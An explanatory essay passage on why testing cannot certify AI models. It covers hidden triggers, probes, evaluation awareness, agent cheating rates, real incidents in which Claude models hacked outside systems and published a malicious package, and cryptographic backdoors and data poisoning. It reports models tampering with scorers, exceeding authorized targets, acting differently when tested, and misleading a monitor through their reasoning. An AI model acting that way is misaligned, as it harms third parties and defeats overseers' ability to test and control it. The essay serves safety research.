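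A trigger can cause large harm only if it comes up often in use and is still hard for the tester to guess, as when certain users hold a secret key. Many rare conditions are easy to guess. A tester who thinks of snow can take the car to a snowy road, and one who knows that some customers are banks can ask about payment libraries. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive questioning helps when triggers are less contrived than ones scattered at random.

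### Adding a probe

White-box access offers another way to look for the trigger. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about its internal state. In Srivastava's theorem, the probe predicts whether the trigger has fired. It flags a share α₁ of the inputs on which the trigger fires and correctly leaves a share α₀ of the other inputs unflagged. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

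A tester can use an imperfect probe to estimate accurately how often the trigger fires. If it fires on a share p of inputs in use, the probe flags a share γp + (1 − α₀) of those inputs, and the tester can solve for p. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger fires, so that γ is 0.8, and it flags 18% of a large sample. Subtracting the 10% expected from false alarms and dividing by 0.8 gives p = 10%.

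To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

(18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η).

For γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from testing. The formula doesn't contain ε, so Srivastava presents probing as a way around the limit on black-box tests.

Most of the advantage comes from the samples of real use, which the black-box tester in the earlier theorems did not have. A tester who has them and can score the loss of each answer can get an accurate enough estimate without a probe, by averaging the loss over ln(2/η)/(2r²) samples, about 740 with the same r and η. Test samples can't replace samples of real use for measuring how bad the triggered answers are. If the trigger appears in one test in a million, 62,000 tests have only a 6% chance of containing it.

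A probe is more useful when nobody can see the harm in the answers, for instance because every reviewer misses the inserted flaws. It can still show how often the trigger fires. With γ = 0.8, about 1,150 samples from real use are enough to estimate that frequency to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

However, the tester must already know the probe's error rates on the hidden behavior. Suppose the tester believes that the probe catches 90% of triggered inputs, but it catches only 10%. Suppose also that it raises false alarms on 10% of other inputs, and the tester knows this. The probe will flag 10% of inputs however often the trigger fires, and the tester will conclude that the trigger never fires. Measuring the true detection rate requires examples of the hidden behavior, which the tester lacks.

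Srivastava's formula for the risk also contains an error. It combines the average loss on flagged inputs with the average loss on unflagged ones, but its correction for the probe's mistakes leaves out the sizes of the two groups. If a trigger fires on 10% of inputs, the loss is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time, then the true risk is 0.1. The formula's estimate, however, approaches 0.012 as the sample grows, which is outside the promised margin of 0.05. Weighting the groups by their sizes fixes the estimate, but the result is the average loss over the whole sample, which the tester could have computed without the probe.

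### Averages over known conditions, and every item in a family

Knowing the conditions of use helps the tester more than the probe does. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study a tester who knows the distribution of inputs in each of K environments, such as a bank and a hospital, and wants to estimate the model's average loss in all of them at once. They assume nothing about how the model works internally.

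If the K environments share no inputs, results from one don't help estimate the average for another, and the tester needs on the order of K/r² tests to estimate every average to within r. If the environments overlap, the tester can draw inputs from one mixed pool and use each result to estimate several averages. For example, an input that makes up 2% of the hospital's requests and 1% of the pool gets double weight in the hospital's average.

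Large weights make an average noisier, because a few results dominate it. Wu and colleagues measure this with the *χ²-radius*, V. For a given pool, they take the average over the pool of (weight − 1)² for each environment and note the largest of the K values. V is the smallest that this largest value can be under any choice of pool. They prove that all K averages are within r, with probability at least 1 − η, after a number of tests on the order of

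(1 + V) log(K/η) / r².

Suppose 1,000 environments each use a different half of the same question bank. If the pool is the whole bank, every weight is 0 or 2, so V is at most 1 and the factor 1 + V is at most 2. Testing each environment separately would replace this factor with 1,000. Wu and colleagues also show that the logarithm of K is unavoidable, even for adaptive testers. Their proof that the dependence on V is unavoidable covers only testers whose pool does not badly underrepresent inputs that some environment favors.

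In the coding assistant example, the theorem shows how much knowing about the bank reduces the number of tests needed. If the pool contains only the original test requests, each request that mentions the library counts 500,000 times toward the bank's average, and the number of tests is multiplied by about 250,000. If half of the pool comes from the bank, no request counts more than twice, and the number of tests is multiplied by at most 2. The tester has to know about the bank to include its requests, and Wu and colleagues leave to future work the case where testers know less about the conditions of use.

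An excellent average is compatible with a few failures, and for some purposes a few are too many. Wu and colleagues therefore also consider claims about every item in a large family, such as all sums of two 32-bit numbers. It takes n = 64 bits to specify one of these sums, so there are 2^64 of them, about 18 quintillion. In their theorem the model is a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and the tester tries to count the inputs on which it fails. If the tester makes T queries and wants the count to within M, and

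T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2),

then no tester can succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit of a given size. The result holds once n is large enough and the permitted size is at least a fixed multiple of n, so even quite small circuits are enough to defeat the tester.

The proof again compares a perfect model with a flawed one, which fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The T queries hit the block with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most 1/4 under the theorem's condition. If they miss it, the tester sees no failures from either model, and no single estimate is within M of both true failure counts, 0 and 2M + 1. If a coin flip decides which model is tested, the tester is therefore wrong with probability at least ¾ × ½ = 3/8, which exceeds the permitted 1/3.

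By this formula, ruling out every failure on 32-bit sums would require more than 2^62 queries, a quarter of all such sums. Counting the failures to within 1,000 would still require more than two quadrillion queries. The flawed model is simple, since it only has to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers. A tester can ask more questions than there are bits in the model's description without identifying the model, because nearly every answer is the expected one and provides almost no information.

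Whether rare failures matter depends on who chooses the inputs. A model that fails on 1,000 of the 2^64 sums will fail about once in 18 quadrillion randomly chosen sums, so an ordinary customer will almost certainly never notice. An attacker who knows which sums fail can trigger a failure at any time.

The theorem also depends on the range of models that the tester has to consider. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among certain bits of its input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that a model computes some parity function, the chance that 20 random tests fail to expose a wrong one is about one in a million. Wu and colleagues prove their impossibility result for circuits and expect it to extend to neural networks.

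### When misbehavior is common

Ordinary tests separate models well when misbehavior is frequent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating could mean tampering with the program that scored the task or reaching the goal by unacceptable means. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

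Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every run were an independent draw, five runs would usually be enough to tell the models at the two extremes apart. The model that cheats 62.8% of the time would complete all five without cheating in only 0.7% of cases, and the model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat at least once in 3.9% of cases. Models with closer rates are harder to rank. For Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

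The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, agents had to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated systems, and all five models tried to get around the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, 20 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one case.

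A model's cheating rate can change sharply with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

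The sight of a teammate's cheat was a trigger in Srivastava's sense, although nobody had planted it. It never occurs when an agent works alone, so ε is zero in solo tests and running more of them will not reveal the effect. It may occur often in a company that runs agents in teams. The habit also persisted on a new problem with no teammates' work on display, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A tester who thinks of this trigger can put an accepted cheat in front of the agent. The effect then appears at a rate of 94%, so two runs will almost certainly show it.

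## Models that can tell a test from real use

A tester can show an agent a teammate's cheating, but can't put the agent in real use without taking the risks of real use. Any feature that distinguishes real use from tests can therefore trigger behavior that never appears in testing. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. The clues can be ordinary, such as messages from a supposed human user that read as if a language model wrote them.

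### What a pass means if the model may recognize the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes a model whose answers may depend on the conversation so far and on a signal z that carries some information about whether the model is being tested. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions, the format of the questions or anything else the model can observe. The paper's theorem assumes that models may use z, that the tester sees only a finite set of conversations, and that some pair of models behave alike in every conversation and under every signal that the test can produce, but differently elsewhere.

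The two models' test records then have the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Passing the test shows only that a model complies when tested, and some models that comply when tested may misbehave in use.

The last assumption nearly contains the conclusion, since a test can't distinguish models that behave the same way throughout it. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such pairs. It adds the signal to the example of the car in the snow. A tester who knows what customers ask can copy their requests word for word, but if something else reveals to the model that it is being tested, it may answer the copies well and the originals badly.

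Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. Over 100,000 episodes under test conditions, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took a dangerous shortcut wherever guardrails were sparse failed 0.008% of the time. Under the conditions of use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 48.4%. An agent that did not seek shortcuts could also pass the test and then fail in use if it had learned to navigate by the guardrails. The test results alone would not show whether an agent had a hidden aim or a gap in its skills.

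A real language model can follow a policy of this kind. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to answer with the label REFUSE when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and COMPLY when told that it was deployed. It gave the intended label for every new request when these statements were worded as in training. When they were reworded, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and about two-thirds of its answers contained neither label.

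The model seems to have learned particular phrases rather than how to recognize a test. When the announcements were reworded, it answered REFUSE to 32% of those announcing an evaluation and 35% of those announcing deployment, so it hardly distinguished the two. A tester could have exposed it by rewording the evaluation announcement, which lowered the rate of REFUSE from 100% to 32%. A model that recognized tests by their substance would be harder to detect.

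Santos-Grueiro also proves a more encouraging result, a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use when the model has little information about which setting it is in. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If tests and real use are equally likely, the total variation distance between the model's behavior in the two settings is at most √(2I).

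Suppose the best possible guess about whether the model is in a test or in real use, based on everything the model can observe, would be right 60% of the time. By the formula for the best test, the TV between what the model observes in the two settings is 0.2. Its behavior can't differ by more than that, because it has no other information about which setting it is in. For a yes-or-no signal, √(2I) gives almost the same figure. A model that never sabotages code in tests could then sabotage it in at most 20% of real cases. That is still far too many, so a tester who relied on this bound would need the best guess to be right barely more than half the time.

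### Why a safe test can give itself away

A test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so a test of whether it would sabotage a power grid can't give it control of a real one. In real use, however, a model has to be able to affect the world to do its job. Researchers call this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. A deceptive model could look for signs that its actions have real effects and behave well until it finds them.

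Developers can make tests more realistic by building detailed imitation environments, replaying requests from past use and faking replies from software tools. These methods remove clues, but they don't remove the underlying difference between tests and real use. To pass the tests and still do harm in real use, a model only has to recognize some real situations that are good opportunities for harm, and it can treat everything else as a test.

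This strategy can work even when tests and real use are almost identical on average. The model could wait for a rare conversation that contains something no developer could fake, such as a network too large and complicated to imitate. It could also look for evidence that it has been in use for a while, such as public discussion of its release.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure for the same reason. To find out whether a model can distinguish tests from real use, researchers need examples of its behavior in both, and they can't collect examples from real use without releasing the model. Comparing its behavior in a pretend test and a pretend deployment doesn't settle the question, because both are tests, and a capable model could recognize both and behave well throughout. Researchers also need examples from real use to check that a probe for evaluation awareness works there.

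Researchers might argue that the pretend settings are easier to tell apart than the real ones, and then show that the model fails even at the easier task. One overlooked clue can defeat this argument. For example, if no test contains a date from next year, any such date is a sign of real use.

One proposal avoids the danger by replacing the untrusted model with human experts, who are helped by AI tools. The experts work in a mixture of safe test environments and environments with real access to coding tools, computing clusters and the internet. They look for clues, such as whether the tools return realistic information, and say which kind of environment they are in. The researchers also train a classifier on records of these sessions to catch patterns the experts miss. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model no more capable than human experts probably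 can't either.

An easier first step is to train a classifier on the prompts alone. If the classifier can tell the tests from real use, the tests are obviously unrealistic. Even if it fails, a model that is free to explore may still find clues that it is being tested.

The proposal describes its result as evidence by analogy and says the method is unlikely to work for models well above human level. Language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from, and they might use this to decide where to look next. The classifier can't correct for this, because it has access only to what the people chose to explore.

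Even a perfect result would rule out only one strategy. A model could still wait for a rare sign that it is in real use, because finding no such sign in 300 real sessions shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of real sessions contain one. The argument also assumes that the model has stable goals and pursues them coherently. A model that behaves more like an actor playing different characters might take on a malicious character after release without having planned to.

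### How often current models suspect a test

Developers now report evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that statements about being in a test appear significantly more often in the model's output than in that of earlier models. The model's internal activations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use.

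A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, gives a turn-by-turn breakdown of this in Anthropic's behavioral tests.

| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in its activations | 9.4% |
| In its activations only | 6.5% |
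| In its text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed most of the clear cases. The internal method probably misses cases too, since it clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated it outright. The internal method found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts.

For later models, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that interpret the model's activations, and a second AI gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos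 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

OpenAI measures a broader habit that it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where players sometimes use knowledge that their characters don't have. For instance, a model may think about how a grader will score its answer without asking whether the scenario is real. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the text a model writes before answering, so a fall in the measured rate could mean that the model is metagaming less or just writing about it less.

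According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the evaluator Apollo Research couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. The site also reports that awareness rises with model size across 15 openly available models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that awareness may be more common than it believes.

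### Whether awareness changes behavior

A model that recognizes every test is no problem for testers if it behaves the same way in real use. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. The company describes the effects of awareness on Sonnet 5's behavior as modest so far. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The 43% figure doesn't provide one, because a model that suspects a test might become more careful or might take more risks, thinking nothing is at stake.

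Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from a benchmark of hard web searches in which the model worked out that it was being tested and decrypted the answers.

The most direct way to measure the effect is to keep the task the same and change what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that tempts agents to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. Going by the measured rates, the total variation distance between Fable 5.2's behavior with and without the line is at least 0.27.

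The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task whose flaws nobody had planted as bait, so its low cheating rates on obvious traps may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Both versions of the prompt were tests, so comparing them shows that the model responds to being told about a test, but not how often it cheats when it believes its situation is real.

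Researchers can try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found activation patterns related to fake or suspicious content and to AI safety, which had grown stronger during training. According to Longterm Wiki, suppressing them cut the rate at which the model mentioned being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern, while misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The model's awareness of being tested may have prevented some misbehavior. But a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also become less careful in general, which would also increase misaligned behavior. Suppressing unrelated patterns by a similar amount helps separate these explanations.

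More realistic tests make models less aware that they are being tested, without altering the models. Longterm Wiki reports that awareness fell by 47.3% with a classifier that screens scenarios for realism in Petri 2.0, a public version of Anthropic's automated testing system. It also reports that awareness is far lower in tests OpenAI builds from real usage. But past usage contains few chances to cause a catastrophe, so such tests are better suited to detecting everyday misbehavior than rare, high-stakes sabotage.

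Training against bad behavior can also affect a model's awareness that it is being tested. When OpenAI trained its o3 model not to scheme, scheming fell, but the rate at which the model stated this awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from recognizing tests. However, the rise is small, and the model may just have become more inclined to mention its suspicions.

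A perfect score is also hard to interpret. After its models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and says readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

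### Judging intent after real break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other people's systems. These cases reverse the usual worry that models will recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later extended the search to roughly 481 million.

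All four cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target computer and retrieve secret text. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third party's system after its own target shut down, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after accidentally making its target unreachable.

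Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the three cases the company then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

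The models may have sincerely believed they were in a simulation, acted recklessly, or knowingly decided to attack real systems. They would respond differently to changes in the evidence depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Stronger signs that the systems are real | A plain statement that they are real | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The model changes its mind and stops | It stops | They match its stated belief |
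| Recklessness | It may admit the risk but continues | It probably stops | They may contain doubts that don't affect its actions |
| Knowing intrusion | It continues | It continues, unless it fears being caught | They represent the systems as real |

Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 case most closely. In its reasoning, the model described the environment as simulated almost every time it addressed the question. Researchers then showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as evidence of a real system. In the original session, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the context had biased the model's reading of the output.

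The copies hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, which makes the comparison less damning. Someone who trusts that statement should discount signs to the contrary, but only up to a point. Even if the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, ten independent clues that are each twice as likely on the real internet bring them to about even. The session ran to nearly 1,900 actions and offered many more than ten clues, but they weren't independent, since a good enough replica would explain many of them at once.

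Researchers got stronger evidence by replaying the session with edits. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious upload, they added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45% of replays, the same rate as before. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the rate.

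The evidence fits recklessness better than an intention to attack real systems. When researchers added a line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. However, a replay is itself an artificial setting, so the model may have taken the added line as a sign that someone was checking its conduct.

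The model answered inconsistently when researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7% of the time. A model that sincerely believed it wasn't affecting real systems might become more confident as a session goes on, but sincere belief makes it harder to explain why the model admitted possible harm more often in private.

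Another experiment suggests that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue. The model stopped 90% of the time when the transcript ended with a reminder to attack only the named systems, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

Anthropic calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own. One tool turns activations into written descriptions, and for 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. If these descriptions are accurate, they would support knowing intrusion in about a fifth of these cases. But the tool can invent things, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarize the text that the model was writing. Overall, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 was reckless and that its reasoning was biased toward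 finishing the task, with no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The other incidents fit different mixtures of belief and recklessness. Opus 4.7 recognized its target as a real company in 89% of its answers to a direct question, and in 75% of answers it also claimed to have permission. It kept interacting with the site just under 70% of the time, and adding a record that showed the company was years old barely changed that rate. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission, which it had hardly ever checked.

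The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When researchers replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint in the original may have been luck rather than a sincere belief giving way to evidence. When the instructions offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Both models behaved as they did partly because they had no working way to quit.

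Anthropic places the most trust in the models' reasoning text and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These sources also depend the most on the model reporting its reasons accurately and honestly. The replays don't depend on such reports, but most began partway through an attack, so the model may partly have been continuing the pattern of the earlier steps. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

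The uncertainty about intent has practical consequences. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it classified the activity as allowed based on the model's talk of a simulation. With the reasoning text removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

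Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can't tell from these runs how either newer model would act on the real internet, and it can't safely repeat the original mistake to find out.

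## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A model that recognizes tests relies on clues, which a tester can try to find and remove. Cryptography lets a malicious trainer choose a trigger that a tester has no feasible way to produce. Such a trigger can be common in use yet impossible to guess, and Srivastava's bounds allow large harm when both are true.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on data it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change the last few digits of a requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

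Their definition compares the training procedure the customer requested with a malicious one that returns both a model and a key. Anyone with the key can change the model's output by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if the two procedures' models are computationally indistinguishable. For *black-box undetectability*, the tester can only query the model, while for *white-box undetectability* the tester receives its complete description, including every weight.

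Under this definition, an undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably less accurate on ordinary data, because measuring accuracy would then reveal it. Almost no ordinary input can therefore contain the trigger.

### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

A *digital signature* proves who wrote a message. The writer uses a secret signing key to compute a string of characters from the message, and anyone can check that string with a matching public key. Phones check signatures before installing updates. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

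Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the key holder controls the answer.

The proof shows that anyone who could detect this backdoor by querying the model could also forge signatures, so detection is infeasible if forgery is. The two models answer identically until a query contains a valid signature, so until then the tester can't tell from the answers which model they have. A tester who does better than guessing must therefore sometimes submit a valid signature without having the signing key. Anyone could run the same test, check each query with the public key and pick out the forgery.

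Suppose the tester has probability p of producing a valid signature at some point during the test. The total variation distance between the two models' transcripts is then at most p, so the tester is right at most (1 + p)/2 of the time. If p is one in a billion, that is 50.00000005%. The bound holds even if the tester chooses each query in light of earlier answers.

A tester with white-box access can read the weights and may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide. The tester would then know that the backdoor exists but still couldn't trigger it, because the weights contain only the public key.

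Being able to train the model may not help a tester either. A trainer can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A tester who tried to train such a network would at least notice that it had not changed.

### Weights that look random

A trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor even from a tester who reads every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for *random Fourier features*, a method using a network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers, which stay fixed, and training adjusts only how the layer's outputs combine into an answer. A malicious trainer can follow this method on the customer's own data and cheat only in drawing the random numbers.

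Honestly drawn random numbers form a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. Maliciously chosen ones look the same from almost every angle, but along one secret direction they fall into evenly spaced layers, called "Gaussian pancakes". The secret direction is the key, and a small change to an input along it reverses the model's answer.

A tester who knew the direction would see the layers at once. If the hidden layer is large enough, the weights contain enough information to find the direction in principle, so the honest and malicious weights are far apart in total variation distance. But a feasible way to tell them apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on that belief.

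White-box access therefore doesn't always overcome the limit on black-box tests. The tester can have evidence that differs between the two models but no feasible way to use it, like Bob with his readings of the spinning coin.

The customer could get past this limit by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the trainer had used them in the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach is also less useful to customers who need the trainer's expertise, because they may not be able to specify the procedure in advance.

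Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other, so a tester who has a triggering input is in a much stronger position. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness, that someone without the key can feasibly find changes to inputs that work even better.

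Later work has extended these results in several directions:

- Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and none of their statistical tests distinguished backdoored models from clean ones, although they did not test the hardness assumption itself.
- Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for a class of deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights does little better than guessing.
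- Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some language models, but only where the honest models also contain deliberately scrambled circuits.
- Draguns and colleagues put backdoors into language models that no feasible search can trigger, even with the weights, although a tester may still detect that they are there.
- Choudhary and colleagues proved a result for pretrained image classifiers, using clean models with added random noise as the comparison.
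- Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, backdoored two widely used kinds of image classifier by a method that they conjecture, but do not prove, is undetectable.

### What a detector needs to know

Most of these theorems assume that the tester has limited computing power. Pichler and colleagues study detectors with unlimited computing power but limited knowledge. In their setting, an attacker may replace a fraction γ of the N training samples with poisoned ones before a standard algorithm trains the model, and the detector has to decide whether this happened. Pichler and colleagues distinguish four types.

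| Type | What the detector has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean samples |
| 3 | The training data and the exact distributions of clean and poisoned samples |

Each type of detector can do everything the lower-numbered types can, so a proof that type 2 must fail also covers types 0 and 1.

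Even type 3 has limits. If TV is the distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned samples, its probability of error is at least

½ − (γN/2) × TV.

Only a fraction γ of the samples are poisoned, so the distance per training sample is γ × TV. Over N samples, the distance can grow at most N-fold. If the attacker poisons 1% of 10,000 samples, and the poisoned samples are at a distance of 0.001 from clean ones, the total distance is at most 0.1 and the detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. If the poisoned samples look nothing like clean ones, TV is close to 1 and the inequality no longer rules out perfect detection.

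Type 2 does far worse, because it doesn't know what the attacker's samples look like. Suppose that a clean sample is equally likely to be any of K possible values. The attacker secretly picks a list of M of them, say one in a thousand, and draws every poisoned sample from that list. The two distributions are then at a distance of at least 0.999, and a detector that had the list would find detection easy. But if M is much larger than N², the poisoned samples will almost never repeat, and without the list they look like any other random selection of values. Averaged over all the lists that the attacker might pick, the detector's error is at least

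½ e^(−N²/(M − N)).

At least one list must produce an error this large. With 10,000 training samples and a list of a trillion values, the bound is 49.995%. The bound approaches 50% as the number of possible values grows without limit, so a detector that makes no assumptions about the attacker can do no better than guessing in the worst case. The proof requires that the clean and poisoned distributions can overlap at least slightly.

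The number of possible values in real data is finite but usually enormous. For small grayscale images of handwritten digits, Pichler and colleagues calculate that detection with an error of 10% would require at least 10^942 training images. For a small table of flower measurements, their lower bound is only about ten samples. They also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough possible values. With ten possible values and a tenth of the data poisoned, their formula guarantees an error below 10% with about 27,000 samples.

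Detectors can still work on known kinds of backdoor. Under the theorem, for each type 2 detector there is some attack that defeats it, but a designer who assumes something about the attack is no longer limited to type 2. For example, a detector that looks for a repeated phrase relies on the poisoned samples sharing one. In the proof, the samples share only their presence on a secret list, so a model trained on them would have no pattern to apply to new inputs. An attacker who wants a working backdoor usually has to give the model such a pattern, which a detector may also be able to find.

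### Whether ordinary training could hide a trigger this well

The cryptographic constructions need a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key. Ordinary training could produce a deceptive model without anyone intending it, but researchers disagree about whether such training could produce anything comparable to a cryptographic backdoor.

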